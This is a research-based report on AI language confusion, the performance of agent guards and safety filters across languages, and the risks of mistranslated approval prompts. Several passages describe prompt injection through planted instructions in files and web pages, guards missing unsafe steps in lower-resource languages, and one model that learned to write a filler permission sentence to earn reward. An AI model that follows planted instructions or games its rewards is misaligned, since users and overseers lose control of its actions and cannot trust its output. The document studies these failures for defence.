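The danger of unreadable questions depends partly on how often models produce them by accident. Researchers call it language confusion when a model writes in a language the user does not expect. The mistake may be one Chinese character in a Hebrew sentence or a whole answer in English for someone who wrote in Thai. In a 2025 test of commercial models, most made small slips in about 1% of responses or fewer. The rate can be far higher when users mix languages or when a small model works on a hard problem.

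### Words, lines and whole responses

Researchers measure language confusion at several levels, and the results can differ greatly. In *Language-Aware Token Boosting*, Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng (2026) had Llama 3 8B, a small and fairly old Meta model, summarise news articles in eight languages. They checked the script of each token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. For lines and whole responses, they used language-identification software.

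| Share in the wrong language | Tokens | Lines | Whole responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, language not specified | 0.2% | 47.1% | 40.6% |
| Hindi, language specified | 1.7% | 8.6% | 0.4% |
| Korean, language specified | 16.7% | 30.8% | 27.3% |

The token check missed nearly all the mistakes in French, because English and French use the same alphabet. In Hindi, almost every summary was in the right language overall, but many contained a line in another language, perhaps an English introduction. A check on whole responses would miss such a line even if it set out the terms of a payment.

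The standard test is the Language Confusion Benchmark from 2024. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) explains that some of its prompts are written in the language expected for the answer, while others are in English and ask for an answer in another language. A response passes only if every line is in the intended language. Mukherjee and colleagues report that top models such as GPT-4o score between 96% and 98%. From this they calculate that ChatGPT, which receives over two billion queries a day, answers more than 40 million of them in the wrong language. That estimate is probably too high, because many of those queries are in English, and models rarely answer English queries in the wrong language.

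A pass rate treats one stray line and ten the same. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Easily Confused*, propose a measure that also reflects how the text is spread across languages:

confusion = −Σ (1 − *p*) log *p* over expected languages − Σ *p* log *p* over unexpected languages

Here *p* is the share of the text in each language. The result is zero if the whole text is in one expected language, and it rises as more of the text is in other languages. But like the pass rates, this measure doesn't account for what the stray words mean, so an unreadable "for everyone" in a question about deleting events counts no more than an unreadable "hello".

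### Rates for leading models

*Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares 14 commercial models on translation from English into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. The researchers used only texts whose reference translations contained no Latin letters, so any Latin letter in a model's translation counted as an error. They counted the responses with at least one Latin letter and, separately, those with at least one Chinese or Japanese character.

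| Model | Responses with stray Latin letters | Responses with stray Chinese or Japanese characters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.35% | 0.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.50% | 0.04% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.67% | 0.57% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 1.06% | 0.67% |
| Grok 4 | 1.21% | 0.18% |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.07% | 2.27% |

This test is strict, since a single character is enough for a model to fail. A model fails even for leaving a brand name in Latin letters, which many readers would understand. The task may also encourage slips into English, because the source text is in English. But a long reply in an ordinary chat gives a model more chances to slip than a short translation does.

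These models date from 2025, and there seem to be no published results on the same test for the leading models of late 2026. The nearest evidence comes from the longer texts in Mukherjee and colleagues' tests of five models from early 2026. All five kept to the requested language almost perfectly in the languages with the most digital text, and differed mainly in languages with less. So German speakers will rarely get a reply in the wrong language by accident, but speakers of some lower-resource languages still face a real risk.

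The measured rate depends heavily on whether researchers count English words as errors. In *TLPO*, Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested four small models in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. When they allowed English words, 3.3% of responses contained a word in the wrong language, and such words made up 0.08% of the text. When they counted English as an error, the share of faulty responses rose to 36.7%. Many of those English words were probably technical terms or abbreviations that users would accept, though users who read no English might not.

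### Why models slip

A model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and usually picks at random among the most likely ones. If one of these belongs to another language, the model may pick it.

Chen and colleagues suspect that language confusion arises partly because models are trained on far more text in some languages than in others. They also cite an earlier finding that confusion tends to occur when the probabilities for the next token are spread fairly evenly over many options.

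Zhang and colleagues found one way in which uneven data could have this effect. Inside the model, a list of numbers called a vector represents the text so far, and another vector represents each possible next token. The token's score is

score = length of the text's vector × length of the token's vector × how closely the two point in the same direction

The direction of a token's vector shows how well the token fits, but a long vector raises the score of any token that fits at all. In one Qwen model, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens had vectors among the longest 5% in the vocabulary, compared with 0.14% of tokens from lower-resource languages. A Chinese word can therefore score higher than a Hebrew word that fits better. Vector length explains only some of the errors, because models also confuse English and Chinese, whose tokens both tend to have long vectors.

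Random sampling of tokens explains only a small part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues looked at the points where this model could switch to the wrong language, and found that a token in the wrong language was the most likely one 57% of the time. Always choosing the most likely token reduced the share of responses with stray Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5% to 4.2%. The model nearly always had a good alternative, though, since a token in the right language was among the three most likely 99% of the time.

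Text from other sources can also change the language a model writes in. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) put a Hindi sentence before English quiz questions, telling the model that the sentence was irrelevant and should be ignored. Llama 3.1 8B still used Hindi script in 58% of its answers, while four other small models did so in about 1% or fewer. Many of Llama's answers were still correct, such as "Colombia" in Hindi letters. For Qwen2.5 3B, one of the other four models, the share of "don't know" answers rose from 35% to 73%.

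An agent often reads web pages and emails in many languages as it works. Models differ widely, so a company needs to test the particular model it uses. The test should include text in other languages, since a model that keeps to English when the whole conversation is in English may switch languages after reading a Hindi web page.

### Filtering tokens and retraining the model

The simplest remedy is to tell the model which language to use. When Ukarapol and colleagues did this for Russian, the share of summaries in the wrong language fell from 92.5% to 2.9%. For Korean it fell from nearly 100% to 27.3%, so an instruction alone may not be enough for a small model.

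Zhang and colleagues add a filter that works while the model is writing. The filter is a small separate network, and the model itself stays the same. Before each new token, three things happen:

1. The filter reads the model's internal representation of the text so far.
2. It predicts which kinds of token would be acceptable next: Chinese or Japanese, Latin script, symbols, or anything else.
3. If the model might pick a token of an unacceptable kind, the filter removes that kind and the model chooses from the rest.

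The filter was trained on the model's own predictions, corrected for differences in vector length. With the filter, the share of responses with stray Latin letters fell from 4.4% to 0.4% in one Qwen model and from 12.1% to 2.0% in a smaller one. Translation quality hardly changed.

The filter's main drawback is that it also discourages legitimate mixing, such as writing "Python" in a Korean sentence. It blocked about 13% of the English words that human judges had found natural. It also cannot distinguish between languages that share a script, so it would not stop an assistant from suddenly asking an English speaker a question in Finnish. Because the filter learns from the model's own predictions, it would probably not stop a model that had used the wrong language from the start.

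Choo and colleagues instead change the model, focusing the training on the exact point of each mistake. They have the model answer a prompt and skip the answer if it contains no words in the wrong language. Otherwise, they find the first token in the wrong language and take the 16 tokens that were most likely at that point. They extend each of these by three tokens to see whether it leads to a character from the wrong language. Training then makes the bad candidates less likely and the good ones more likely, while keeping the good ones in roughly their original proportions.

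Choo and colleagues' method raised the share of clean responses from 96.7% to 99.2%, while average accuracy on other tasks fell from 58.4% to 58.1%. Ordinary training on whole example answers produced almost as many clean responses but cut accuracy to 50.7%. When Choo and colleagues counted English as an error, their method raised the share of clean responses from 63.3% to 77.6%, and accuracy fell by about two percentage points. They think this loss occurs because models rely on English for much of their knowledge and reasoning.

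A company would therefore have reason to tolerate English terms in a general chat. A payment question is short and requires little reasoning, so blocking unexpected languages there should do much less harm.

### Users who mix languages

Many people mix languages in one message, which may make it unclear which language the reply should be in. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, looked at 335 real chatbot conversations that mixed Korean and English. Users stated which language they wanted in only 45 of them, about 13%.

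The researchers then wrote test prompts of this kind and asked native speakers which language they would expect in reply. One prompt was an English question about why people do warm-up sets before exercise, with "warm-up sets" and "exercise" in Korean. The speakers expected a reply in English, the language of the sentence's grammar.

When English sentences contained Korean nouns, Gemini 3 Pro replied in English only 22% of the time and GPT-5.1 only 24%. With Chinese nouns, GPT-5.1 replied in English 9% of the time. But when Korean sentences contained English nouns, the models replied in Korean over 99% of the time. All the models almost always used the right language when the prompt specified it, so the errors did not come from an inability to write in that language. The reply language depended heavily on how much of the prompt was in Korean letters and on the language of its last word.

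These errors usually do limited harm, because most people who mix two languages can read both to some extent. The exceptions are people who know only a few words of one language. An American living in Seoul might write to an assistant in English but use the Korean names of local banks and dishes. If the assistant then asks her in Korean about a payment, she may not be able to read the question.

Giving models a general rule for choosing the language helped some and harmed others. Gemini 3 Pro's success on the English sentences rose from 22% to 97%, while Qwen 2.5's fell from 75% to 26%. Training a different model on about 1,000 examples raised its success from 57% to 66%. Stating the language worked much better than either, and an application can do this if it has already asked the user which language to use.

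The right language can also depend on the task. Someone who pastes in an English letter and asks in Korean for a summary probably wants the summary in Korean. If they ask for the letter to be corrected, they want the corrected letter in English. If an agent then asks whether to send it, the question should be in Korean, even though the corrected letter is in English. The language of the agent's latest output is therefore a poor guide to the language of a confirmation.

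Oh and colleagues kept only prompts for which at least two of the native speakers agreed on the expected language. In real conversations, people will sometimes disagree about which language the reply to a given message should be in, so no rule can suit everyone.

### The language of visible reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some products show it to the user. A user who can read this reasoning may notice, before an agent acts, that it has misunderstood the task. But the reasoning is often in a different language from the answer.

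Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, gave six openly available models mathematics and science questions in 11 languages and told them which language to reason in. The models often reverted to English or Chinese. One large model almost always reasoned in English when told to use French. The researchers then started the model's reasoning for it with a sentence in the requested language, saying that it would think in that language. These are the results for that large model:

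| Questions | Reasoning in the requested language, before and after | Correct answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% |
| Advanced science | 42.3% → 96.6% | 40.3% → 33.4% |
| School mathematics | 94.0% → 98.8% | 70.2% → 71.7% |

The opening sentence made the reasoning far more readable for the user, but the model answered fewer of the hard questions correctly. Its accuracy on school mathematics did not fall. Further training on as few as 100 examples also made a smaller model use the requested language more often, but again reduced its accuracy somewhat.

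Part of the loss comes from reasoning in another language, not only from misunderstanding questions written in it. *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026) kept the questions in English and changed only the language of the reasoning, and accuracy still fell substantially. According to *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), instructions and opening sentences make a model reason in a language more often only if it can already reason at length in that language.

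In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) rewarded a small Qwen model for reasoning in Japanese and answering correctly. The model had already been trained on a large amount of extra Japanese text. After the reward training, it used Japanese in all its reasoning, even when the questions were in English. The same rewards had almost no effect on the original Qwen model, which used Japanese in only 3% of its reasoning after 15,000 training steps.

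Jinnai's model scored about as well on most tests in English as models that reasoned in English, but did worse on Japanese versions of the mathematics and science tests. It also scored lower than the model it was built from on tests of Japanese social and moral judgement. Jinnai concludes that reasoning in English is still stronger, but also cites work on German, French, Italian and Spanish that reported little loss.

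The trade-off has probably shrunk for languages with plenty of training text, but it has not disappeared. The studies used different models and questions, so their losses cannot be compared directly. Qi and colleagues mostly made existing models do something they had not learned to do, while Jinnai trained a model to do it, which may explain much of the difference. Few developers will train models this way for Amharic or Igbo, which have much less training text.

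A model can also reason in one language and answer in another. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, measured the two separately on mathematics problems in eight languages. One Qwen model never reasoned in Arabic when told to, yet for each of the eight languages it answered in the requested language at least 90% of the time, even on the hardest problems. An agent could likewise reason in English and ask its question in Arabic.

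Smaller models were less reliable at answering in the user's language. One with seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, gave 98.1% of its answers to easy Bengali problems in Bengali, but only 0.5% on problems one level harder. Its accuracy rose slightly, from 47.5% to 50.9%, probably because it had switched to a language in which it reasons better. Someone checking only accuracy would have seen an improvement, even though a user who reads only Bengali could have read almost none of the answers to the harder problems. Testing an agent only on simple requests could miss the same failure on complicated ones.

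The language of the final question matters more for a user's protection than the language of the reasoning. Jinnai warns that visible reasoning does not necessarily reflect how a model reached its answer, so even users who can read it should not rely on it too much. His own model began its reasoning 85% of the time with a question about whether it was permitted to solve the problem. He suspects that the model learned to write this sentence to reach the minimum length that earned a reward. A user who saw it every day would soon learn to ignore a sentence that looks like a request for permission.

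### When harmless slips hide a dangerous one

Stray phrases could also make attacks harder to notice. Users who often see harmless stray text have good reason to dismiss it, and they may then dismiss a phrase an attacker planted. This is an inference, since none of these studies tested how users react to stray text.

Reducing language confusion could improve security even if every slip it prevented was harmless, because users would have much more reason to check the stray phrases that remained. Suppose that 67 in every 10,000 responses contain harmless stray text, which is GPT-5 Chat's rate for Latin letters, and that one in 10,000 contains a planted phrase, which is an invented figure. Only one stray phrase in 68 is then dangerous, so a user who ignores them all is nearly always right. If a filter removed nine tenths of the harmless ones, about one in eight of the remaining phrases would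 be dangerous.

The effect may be weaker in practice, because users might learn to ignore a single Chinese character in a sentence and still be alarmed by a whole question that expects a "yes". But Anthropic's testers approved more dangerous commands after seeing many prompts, even though they could read them. Users would have even less information for judging a phrase they could not read.

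## Do automated safety checks work equally well in every language?

Software may still protect a user who cannot read a question. Some systems include a guard, a separate model that checks whether an agent's next action is safe and can block it. A guard may handle many languages, so it could stop a bad payment that the user approved without understanding. The best guards work about equally well in the few languages researchers have compared. Many smaller guards do not, but companies have reason to use them because they are cheap and can run on a company's own computers.

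### Changing only the language of the request

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) introduces LinguaGuardBench, a test built from 1,220 recorded steps by agents working with bank accounts, travel bookings, workplace chat and office files. Of these steps, 868 are labelled safe and 352 unsafe. The guard receives the user's request, what the agent has done so far, and the action it is about to take.

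The researchers translated only the user's request, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. The proposed action and the correct verdict stayed the same. If an agent is about to pay a stranger instead of the electricity company, the payment is wrong whether the user asked in English or Amharic.

Guards sometimes change their verdicts by chance, so the researchers also changed the spacing of the English requests without changing their meaning, and counted how many verdicts changed. They also reworded the English requests in six ways, including one with typing errors and one in a politer style, to check whether guards were reacting to the language or just to different words.

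They tested 19 guards, from leading commercial models to small open ones. These are the results for five of them in Amharic, with changes in percentage points. The number at the end of a name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Guard | Unsafe steps blocked in English | Change in Amharic | Safe steps blocked in English | Change in Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.7% | 0.0 | 1.2% | 0.0 |
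| Qwen 3.8 27B | 100% | 0.0 | 35.0% | +0.2 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 97.7% | +1.7 | 33.8% | +5.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 100% | 0.0 | 30.3% | +2.8 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.0% | −7.4 | 17.2% | −1.4 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same error rates in all five languages. The error rates of two other leading models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.2, shifted by about one point at most, but the researchers tested them only in German, French and Turkish.

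Some mid-sized guards blocked more safe steps when the request was in Amharic. Nemotron 3.5 30B blocked about 43 more of the 868 safe steps than in English, which is a nuisance but does not let more attacks through. Nemotron Nano 9B made the more dangerous error, missing about 26 more of the 352 unsafe steps in Amharic. But it had already missed 162 of them in English, so its general weakness matters much more than its trouble with Amharic.

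Guards were generally less stable in languages with less training text. Among nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translating requests changed 1.5% of verdicts in French and 4.4% in Amharic, beyond those that changed by chance. Rewording the request in English had less effect than translating it. Amharic was the only one of the five languages not written in Latin letters, so the unfamiliar script may explain part of the difference.

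The four guards built specifically to judge agents' actions changed their verdicts the most. One of them, ShieldAgent, changed 12.1% of its verdicts in Swahili. Some of these changes were improvements. ShieldAgent blocked 43.8% of safe steps in English and fewer in every other language, without missing significantly more attacks.

A safety check can work badly for one request in another language even when its average error rate barely changes. A guard called TS-Guard blocked 12% of an agent's steps when a user asked in English for a highly rated hotel in Paris, but 92% when the same request was in Turkish. Across all requests, its rate of blocking safe steps rose by only 2.8 points in Turkish, but a user making that request would find the agent almost useless and might well switch the guard off.

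The results for Swahili and Amharic are less certain because neither researcher reads those languages. They relied on two models and on back-translation, which means translating a text back into its original language and comparing it with the original. Gemini 3.8 Flash also wrote the translations, which could have made them easier for it to judge. The 1,220 steps came from only 58 different requests, so the true margins of error are probably wider than the published ones.

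### A guard that does not need the request

Demirkiran and Ernstberger also ran Gemini 3.8 Flash without showing it the user's request. It gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons, so on this test it could tell safe steps from unsafe ones from the agent's behaviour alone.

A guard that ignores the user's request is unaffected by the request's language, but some actions are wrong only because of what the user asked for. The customer in Luitel's example told the agent to find a shirt and not to buy it. Without that instruction, buying a shirt for under $30 looks harmless. LinguaGuardBench could not test well whether guards can check an action against a request in another language, because the agents' own notes often repeated the request in English.

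The agent's English notes may also explain some of the changed verdicts. Several guards changed more verdicts when the notes repeated a request that was now in another language, possibly because they treated the mismatch as a warning sign. Others changed more when nothing repeated the request, which suggests that they treated the foreign language itself as a warning sign.

LinguaGuardBench varied the language of the user's request but not that of the agent's question, so it did not test whether a guard would flag an agent that used Finnish to ask an English speaker to approve a payment. A guard could correctly classify the payment as safe and still let through a question the user could not read.

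### Filters that judge messages

Other safety systems judge the text of a message rather than an action. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five such systems in eleven languages. They used harmful and harmless messages that share the same words, such as a slur used as an insult and the same slur used with pride by the group it targets. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was less accurate than an individual native speaker.

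Some harmful messages can't be recognised from their words alone. Sabadin and colleagues give the example "don't tell your mum about our chats". A stranger might send this to isolate a child, or an older sister might send it while planning a surprise present. A list of dangerous words would not help a filter tell these apart, whatever language the list was translated into.

More capable systems did better in nine of the eleven languages, but in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters they still performed close to chance. The gap between the best- and worst-served languages therefore widened as systems improved.

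A filter can look fair in a language it handles poorly. If it flags nothing in that language, it never wrongly blocks a harmless message, but it also misses every harmful one. Other filters block too much. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes training designed to stop a guard from treating any non-Latin script as a sign of danger. A guard that does this might catch most harmful messages in Amharic only because it blocks most messages in Amharic. Researchers therefore have to measure both missed harmful messages and wrongly blocked harmless ones in each language.

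*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested automated safety checks in ten African languages, using prompts about realistic local situations that native speakers had checked. Nearly half of the dedicated guards scored 53.1% or less at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones, which is little better than guessing because about half of the prompts were harmful. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harm, while most of the other guards tended to block too much.

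General-purpose models did better than the dedicated guards, so a product sold as a guard is not necessarily the safer choice. Azime and colleagues trained a guard with 270 million parameters on African-language examples, and it performed about as well as guards many times larger.

### When a harmless answer is not a refusal

Suppose someone asks an assistant in Igbo how to do something dangerous, and it replies with garbled sentences about another subject. A test that counts only harmful answers would record this as a success. But the assistant has not recognised the danger, and it might answer a question about first aid just as badly.

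In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) distinguished between a model failing to understand a request and refusing it. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests in English, Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. In a separate test, they asked the models to summarise in English what the user wanted. Four small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, identified the goal of 99.2% of the English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in the four lower-resource languages, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

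In the main test, each request referred to a web page the model could open. The table shows what the four small models did after opening it. The second and third rows are estimates from a sample of answers.

| Answers from small models | English | Lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 64.3% | 52.7% |
| Unusable or misunderstood | 8.2% | 22.0% |
| Refusals | About 25% | About 25% |

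In lower-resource languages, the models refused about as often as in English but produced far more useless answers, so the first row alone makes them look safer than they were. Excluding requests to reproduce copyrighted text, the share of harmful answers hardly changed for requests the models understood (67.9% in English and 71.0% in the lower-resource languages), but fell from 63.8% to 53.7% for requests they did not understand.

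Four commercial models understood the lower-resource languages much better, and after opening the page they gave harmful answers more often in those languages (60.7%) than in English (46.5%). The share was highest in Chinese and Hindi, at 67.2%. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The models also opened the page more often when the harmful request was in another language. Across all ten models, the average rose from 46.9% in English to 67.4%. With harmless requests, the four commercial models opened the page about 95% of the time in both English and Igbo, so they had become worse at telling which requests to turn down, not more likely to use the tool in general. An agent's decision to use a tool can matter more than its answer, since some tools send money or delete files.

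Nawal and colleagues used GPT-4o to label most answers. Its ratings matched a native speaker's for 85% of a sample in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi. No native speakers checked its ratings in the four lower-resource languages, so those results are less certain. The counts of how often a model opened the page did not depend on these ratings.

Azime and colleagues found the same confusion between inability and refusal in African languages, and call it "incidental non-assistance". They had a model score each answer for safety and language quality. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 96.7% for safety in the African languages and 98.8% in English. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, averaged 32.2% in the African languages and 76.0% in English. Its language quality scores were 8.4% in the African languages and 74.1% in English, so many of its African-language answers would have been of little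 use even for ordinary requests. The scoring model was also a GPT-5.6 model, and may have favoured Luna.

Poorly chosen test questions can also lead researchers to mistake a model's inability for safety. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes 100 harmful requests put to Llama 3.1 8B in six languages. The analysis leaves out the 25 about copyright because they tested the model's ability rather than its safety. On the other 75, the model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. With only 75 English requests, the true English rate could still be a few per cent. A small guard model labelled the answers, and it may have been less reliable outside English.

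One possible explanation is that models learn to recognise harm mainly from English examples. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that harmful requests in low-resource languages connect only weakly to the patterns inside a model that represent harm in English. This correlation does not prove that the weak connection causes the unsafe answers.

### What government testers found

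Government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom, and the European Commission, ran two joint tests and published the results in January 2026. People fluent in each language read the answers, so these tests depended less on automated judges than most other studies did.

The first test, reported in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), covered conversation with Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. Both models came out in 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The models usually did slightly worse in other languages than in English, but never by more than about 10–15%. On privacy, they did worse in English than in several other languages.

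Some of the "acceptable" answers would not have helped the user much. When the testers wrote in Cantonese, one model replied entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin 42% of the time. Many Cantonese speakers can read Mandarin, but a refusal in English could leave them with no usable advice. Other answers mixed languages, and in several languages the models sometimes gave a warning and then provided part of the harmful help. A user who could read only the warning would be misled about the whole answer.

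Refusals also took different forms. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid a blunt "no", which can sound rude. Farsi refusals often began with an explanation, and the automated judge missed any refusal that didn't come at the start. Someone who reads Farsi poorly might miss them too.

In the second test in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each language, all involving fraud or sensitive information. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a planted instruction. In the rest, the request was harmless but vague or unexpectedly risky.

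The larger model behaved safely in 57.1% of the 156 tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi. The smaller model did so in 24.4% and 20.5%. To pass, an agent had to refuse harmful requests outright without refusing harmless ones. In the vague or risky tasks, it also failed if it could not use its tools properly, so these figures partly reflect competence.

When the user's request was harmless but someone had planted an instruction, both models acted more safely in Farsi than in English. Seah and colleagues suspect that the agents were worse at following planted instructions in Farsi. The agents' tools failed much more often in Farsi, and the agents often left harmful tasks half done that they had completed in English. The testers expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

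Leading models are already quite capable in some lower-resource languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports performance scores for the company's models of 94.0% to 99.2% in Swahili and 87.0% to 98.5% in Yoruba. Developers therefore cannot rely for long on models' poor performance in lower-resource languages to limit the harm.

The languages did not rank consistently in the agent test. The smaller model passed 35% of its tasks in French and 24% in English. Each result came from a single run, and a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks.

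The testers also compared their own judgements with those of two judge models. The models' judgements differed from the testers' in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model and the language, and the gap was usually widest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili (Swahili). In one case, a judge model's output mentioned that an agent had started a harmful task but still classed the response as an outright refusal. A company that tests its safeguards with an automated judge may therefore get its least reliable results in the languages where it most needs reliable ones.

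### Evidence that the gap is small or reversed

Some recent results look much better. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) covers 14 models in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. A score of 1 means full refusal of a harmful request, and 0 means full compliance. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 in all four languages.

But the companies' own filters had blocked every prompt before it reached either model. This is good evidence that the filters recognised these harmful prompts in all four languages. It does not show how the models would have behaved without the filters. The study also did not measure how many harmless requests the filters block, so a filter that blocked everything would get the same perfect score.

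The other 12 models scored on average only 0.03 lower across all four languages than in English, which works out at about 0.04 lower when English is excluded from the four. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 across all four, which works out at about 0.49 in the other three. All four languages have plenty of training text, so these results cannot be extended to Amharic or Igbo.

Some models are less safe in English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) compares 61 configurations of commercial models in ten languages, and 22 of them were more vulnerable in English than in lower-resource languages. Some of the apparent safety in those languages may reflect the models' failure to understand them, and native speakers confirmed that serious mistranslations had distorted some individual results. Still, the pattern is common enough that a company can't assume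 English is always its safest language.

### When both the user and the guard miss a harmful request

A small drop in a guard's performance matters more when the user cannot read the approval question. In this example, with invented numbers, an agent proposes 1,000 harmful payments. A payment goes through only if the user approves it and the guard fails to block it. A user who can read the questions rejects 60% of the payments, and a user who cannot read them approves every payment.

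| Harmful payments that go through | User catches 60% | User catches none |
|---|---|---|
| Guard catches 90% | 40 | 100 |
| Guard catches 83% | 68 | 170 |

If the user can read the questions and the guard is working at its best, the user approves 400 of 1,000 harmful payments and the guard misses a tenth of those, so 40 (4%) go through. If the user cannot read the questions and the guard also works less well in that language, 170 (17%) go through. Most of the increase comes from losing the user's judgement, which alone raises the number from 40 to 100. The weaker guard alone raises it to 68.

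The figures for the user who catches 60% are correct only if the guard is no more likely to miss a payment that has fooled the user than one the user would catch. This assumption is probably too optimistic, because a convincing false invoice could fool both. If every payment that the better guard missed also fooled the user, 100 would go through instead of 40. The figures for the user who catches nothing do not depend on this assumption.

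The drop from 90% to 83% is about the size of Nemotron Nano 9B's loss in Amharic, but none of the guards in LinguaGuardBench that started near 90% lost that much. With a guard like Gemini 3.8 Flash, which blocked 97.7% of unsafe steps in every language tested, 23 of the 1,000 payments would go through if the user caught none, and about 9 if the user caught 60%. A strong guard makes the language gap much less dangerous, but it does not help the user refuse payments that are safe but unwanted.

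The example also assumes that the guard blocks whatever it catches. If the guard instead asks the user to confirm suspicious payments, but the question is also in a language the user cannot read and the user presses "Yes" to everything, all 1,000 harmful payments go through, however good the guard is. For such users, the guard needs to block the payment, or hold it until the system has asked again in a language they understand.

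## Can machine translation close the gap?

When a user cannot read a question, a machine can translate it in seconds, at very little cost and in far more languages than any company's staff could cover. But a person who needs a translation usually cannot judge it, because checking it properly means reading the original as well as the translation.

### A fluent sentence with the wrong meaning

A fluent translation can still be wrong, and it lacks the clumsy grammar that can warn a reader of a mistake. Suppose an agent writes in English, "Pay £184 today? This will start monthly payments." The user reads only Spanish and sees one of these versions.

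| Translation | What the user sees | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | ¿Pagar 184 £ hoy? Esto iniciará pagos mensuales. | Pay £184 today? This will start monthly payments. |
| Negation reversed | ¿Pagar 184 £ hoy? Esto no iniciará pagos mensuales. | Pay £184 today? This will not start monthly payments. |
| Amount changed | ¿Pagar 148 £ hoy? Esto iniciará pagos mensuales. | Pay £148 today? This will start monthly payments. |

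All three versions are good Spanish. The second adds one two-letter word to the first, and the third swaps two digits. A user with the bill in front of him might notice the wrong amount. But if he sees the second version, he has no reason to doubt it and will agree to a single payment while the agent sets up a monthly one. The mistranslated request in the Cruz-Zamora case was also grammatical.

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists errors of this kind in translated exam questions that researchers use to test AI models. In one Slovenian question, "without resolve" became "with decision". In a Danish law question, a 200-acre piece of land later became 200 hectares, about two and a half times as large. Another Danish translation turned 2 miles into 3 km, which would be fine in a travel guide but changes the answer to an arithmetic problem.

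Reversed negations are probably rare in languages with plenty of training text. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, tested six fairly small open models in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, which almost always translated negation correctly. The researchers then deliberately reversed the meaning. They measured how a model's internal activity differed between sentences with and without a negation, and added or subtracted that difference while the model translated. When Gemma 3 12B translated from English, this inserted a false negation 99% of the time and removed a real one 95% of the time. The rest of the sentence was largely unchanged, so a translation can reverse a crucial point and otherwise look correct.

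Another model can check for such errors. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) describes instructions for models that check English-to-German translations for errors, including reversed or altered negations, wrong numbers, dates or names, and changes that affect health or safety. Under one set of instructions, the model passes a translation if it is uncertain. This reduces false alarms, but for a payment question it would be safer to hold back any translation the checker is unsure about.

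### Judging a translation without reading it

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested how well people judge translations they cannot read. They recruited 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish, and analysed the answers of 72. Each participant saw 20 English sentences about COVID-19 with Spanish translations, and decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual person to review it first. The researchers chose ten safe and ten unsafe translations, based on the judgements of five bilingual annotators. Most of the unsafe ones contained a serious error that researchers had planted, such as an altered or missing detail.

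Participants first decided without help. They then judged the same translation again with one of four aids, which the researchers had assigned at random:

- Error highlights: software marked suspicious words in the Spanish text and coloured them by severity.
- An explanation: a language model assessed the translation in a few English sentences.
- A back-translation: Google Translate turned the Spanish back into English.
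- A question-and-answer table: a language model wrote questions about the English sentence, then answered them once from the original and once from the back-translation. The colour of the answers showed whether they matched.

| Aid | Correct decisions without it | Correct decisions with it | Safe translations recognised with it | Unsafe translations recognised with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 75.3% | 54.6% |
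| Explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Question-and-answer table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 68.7% |

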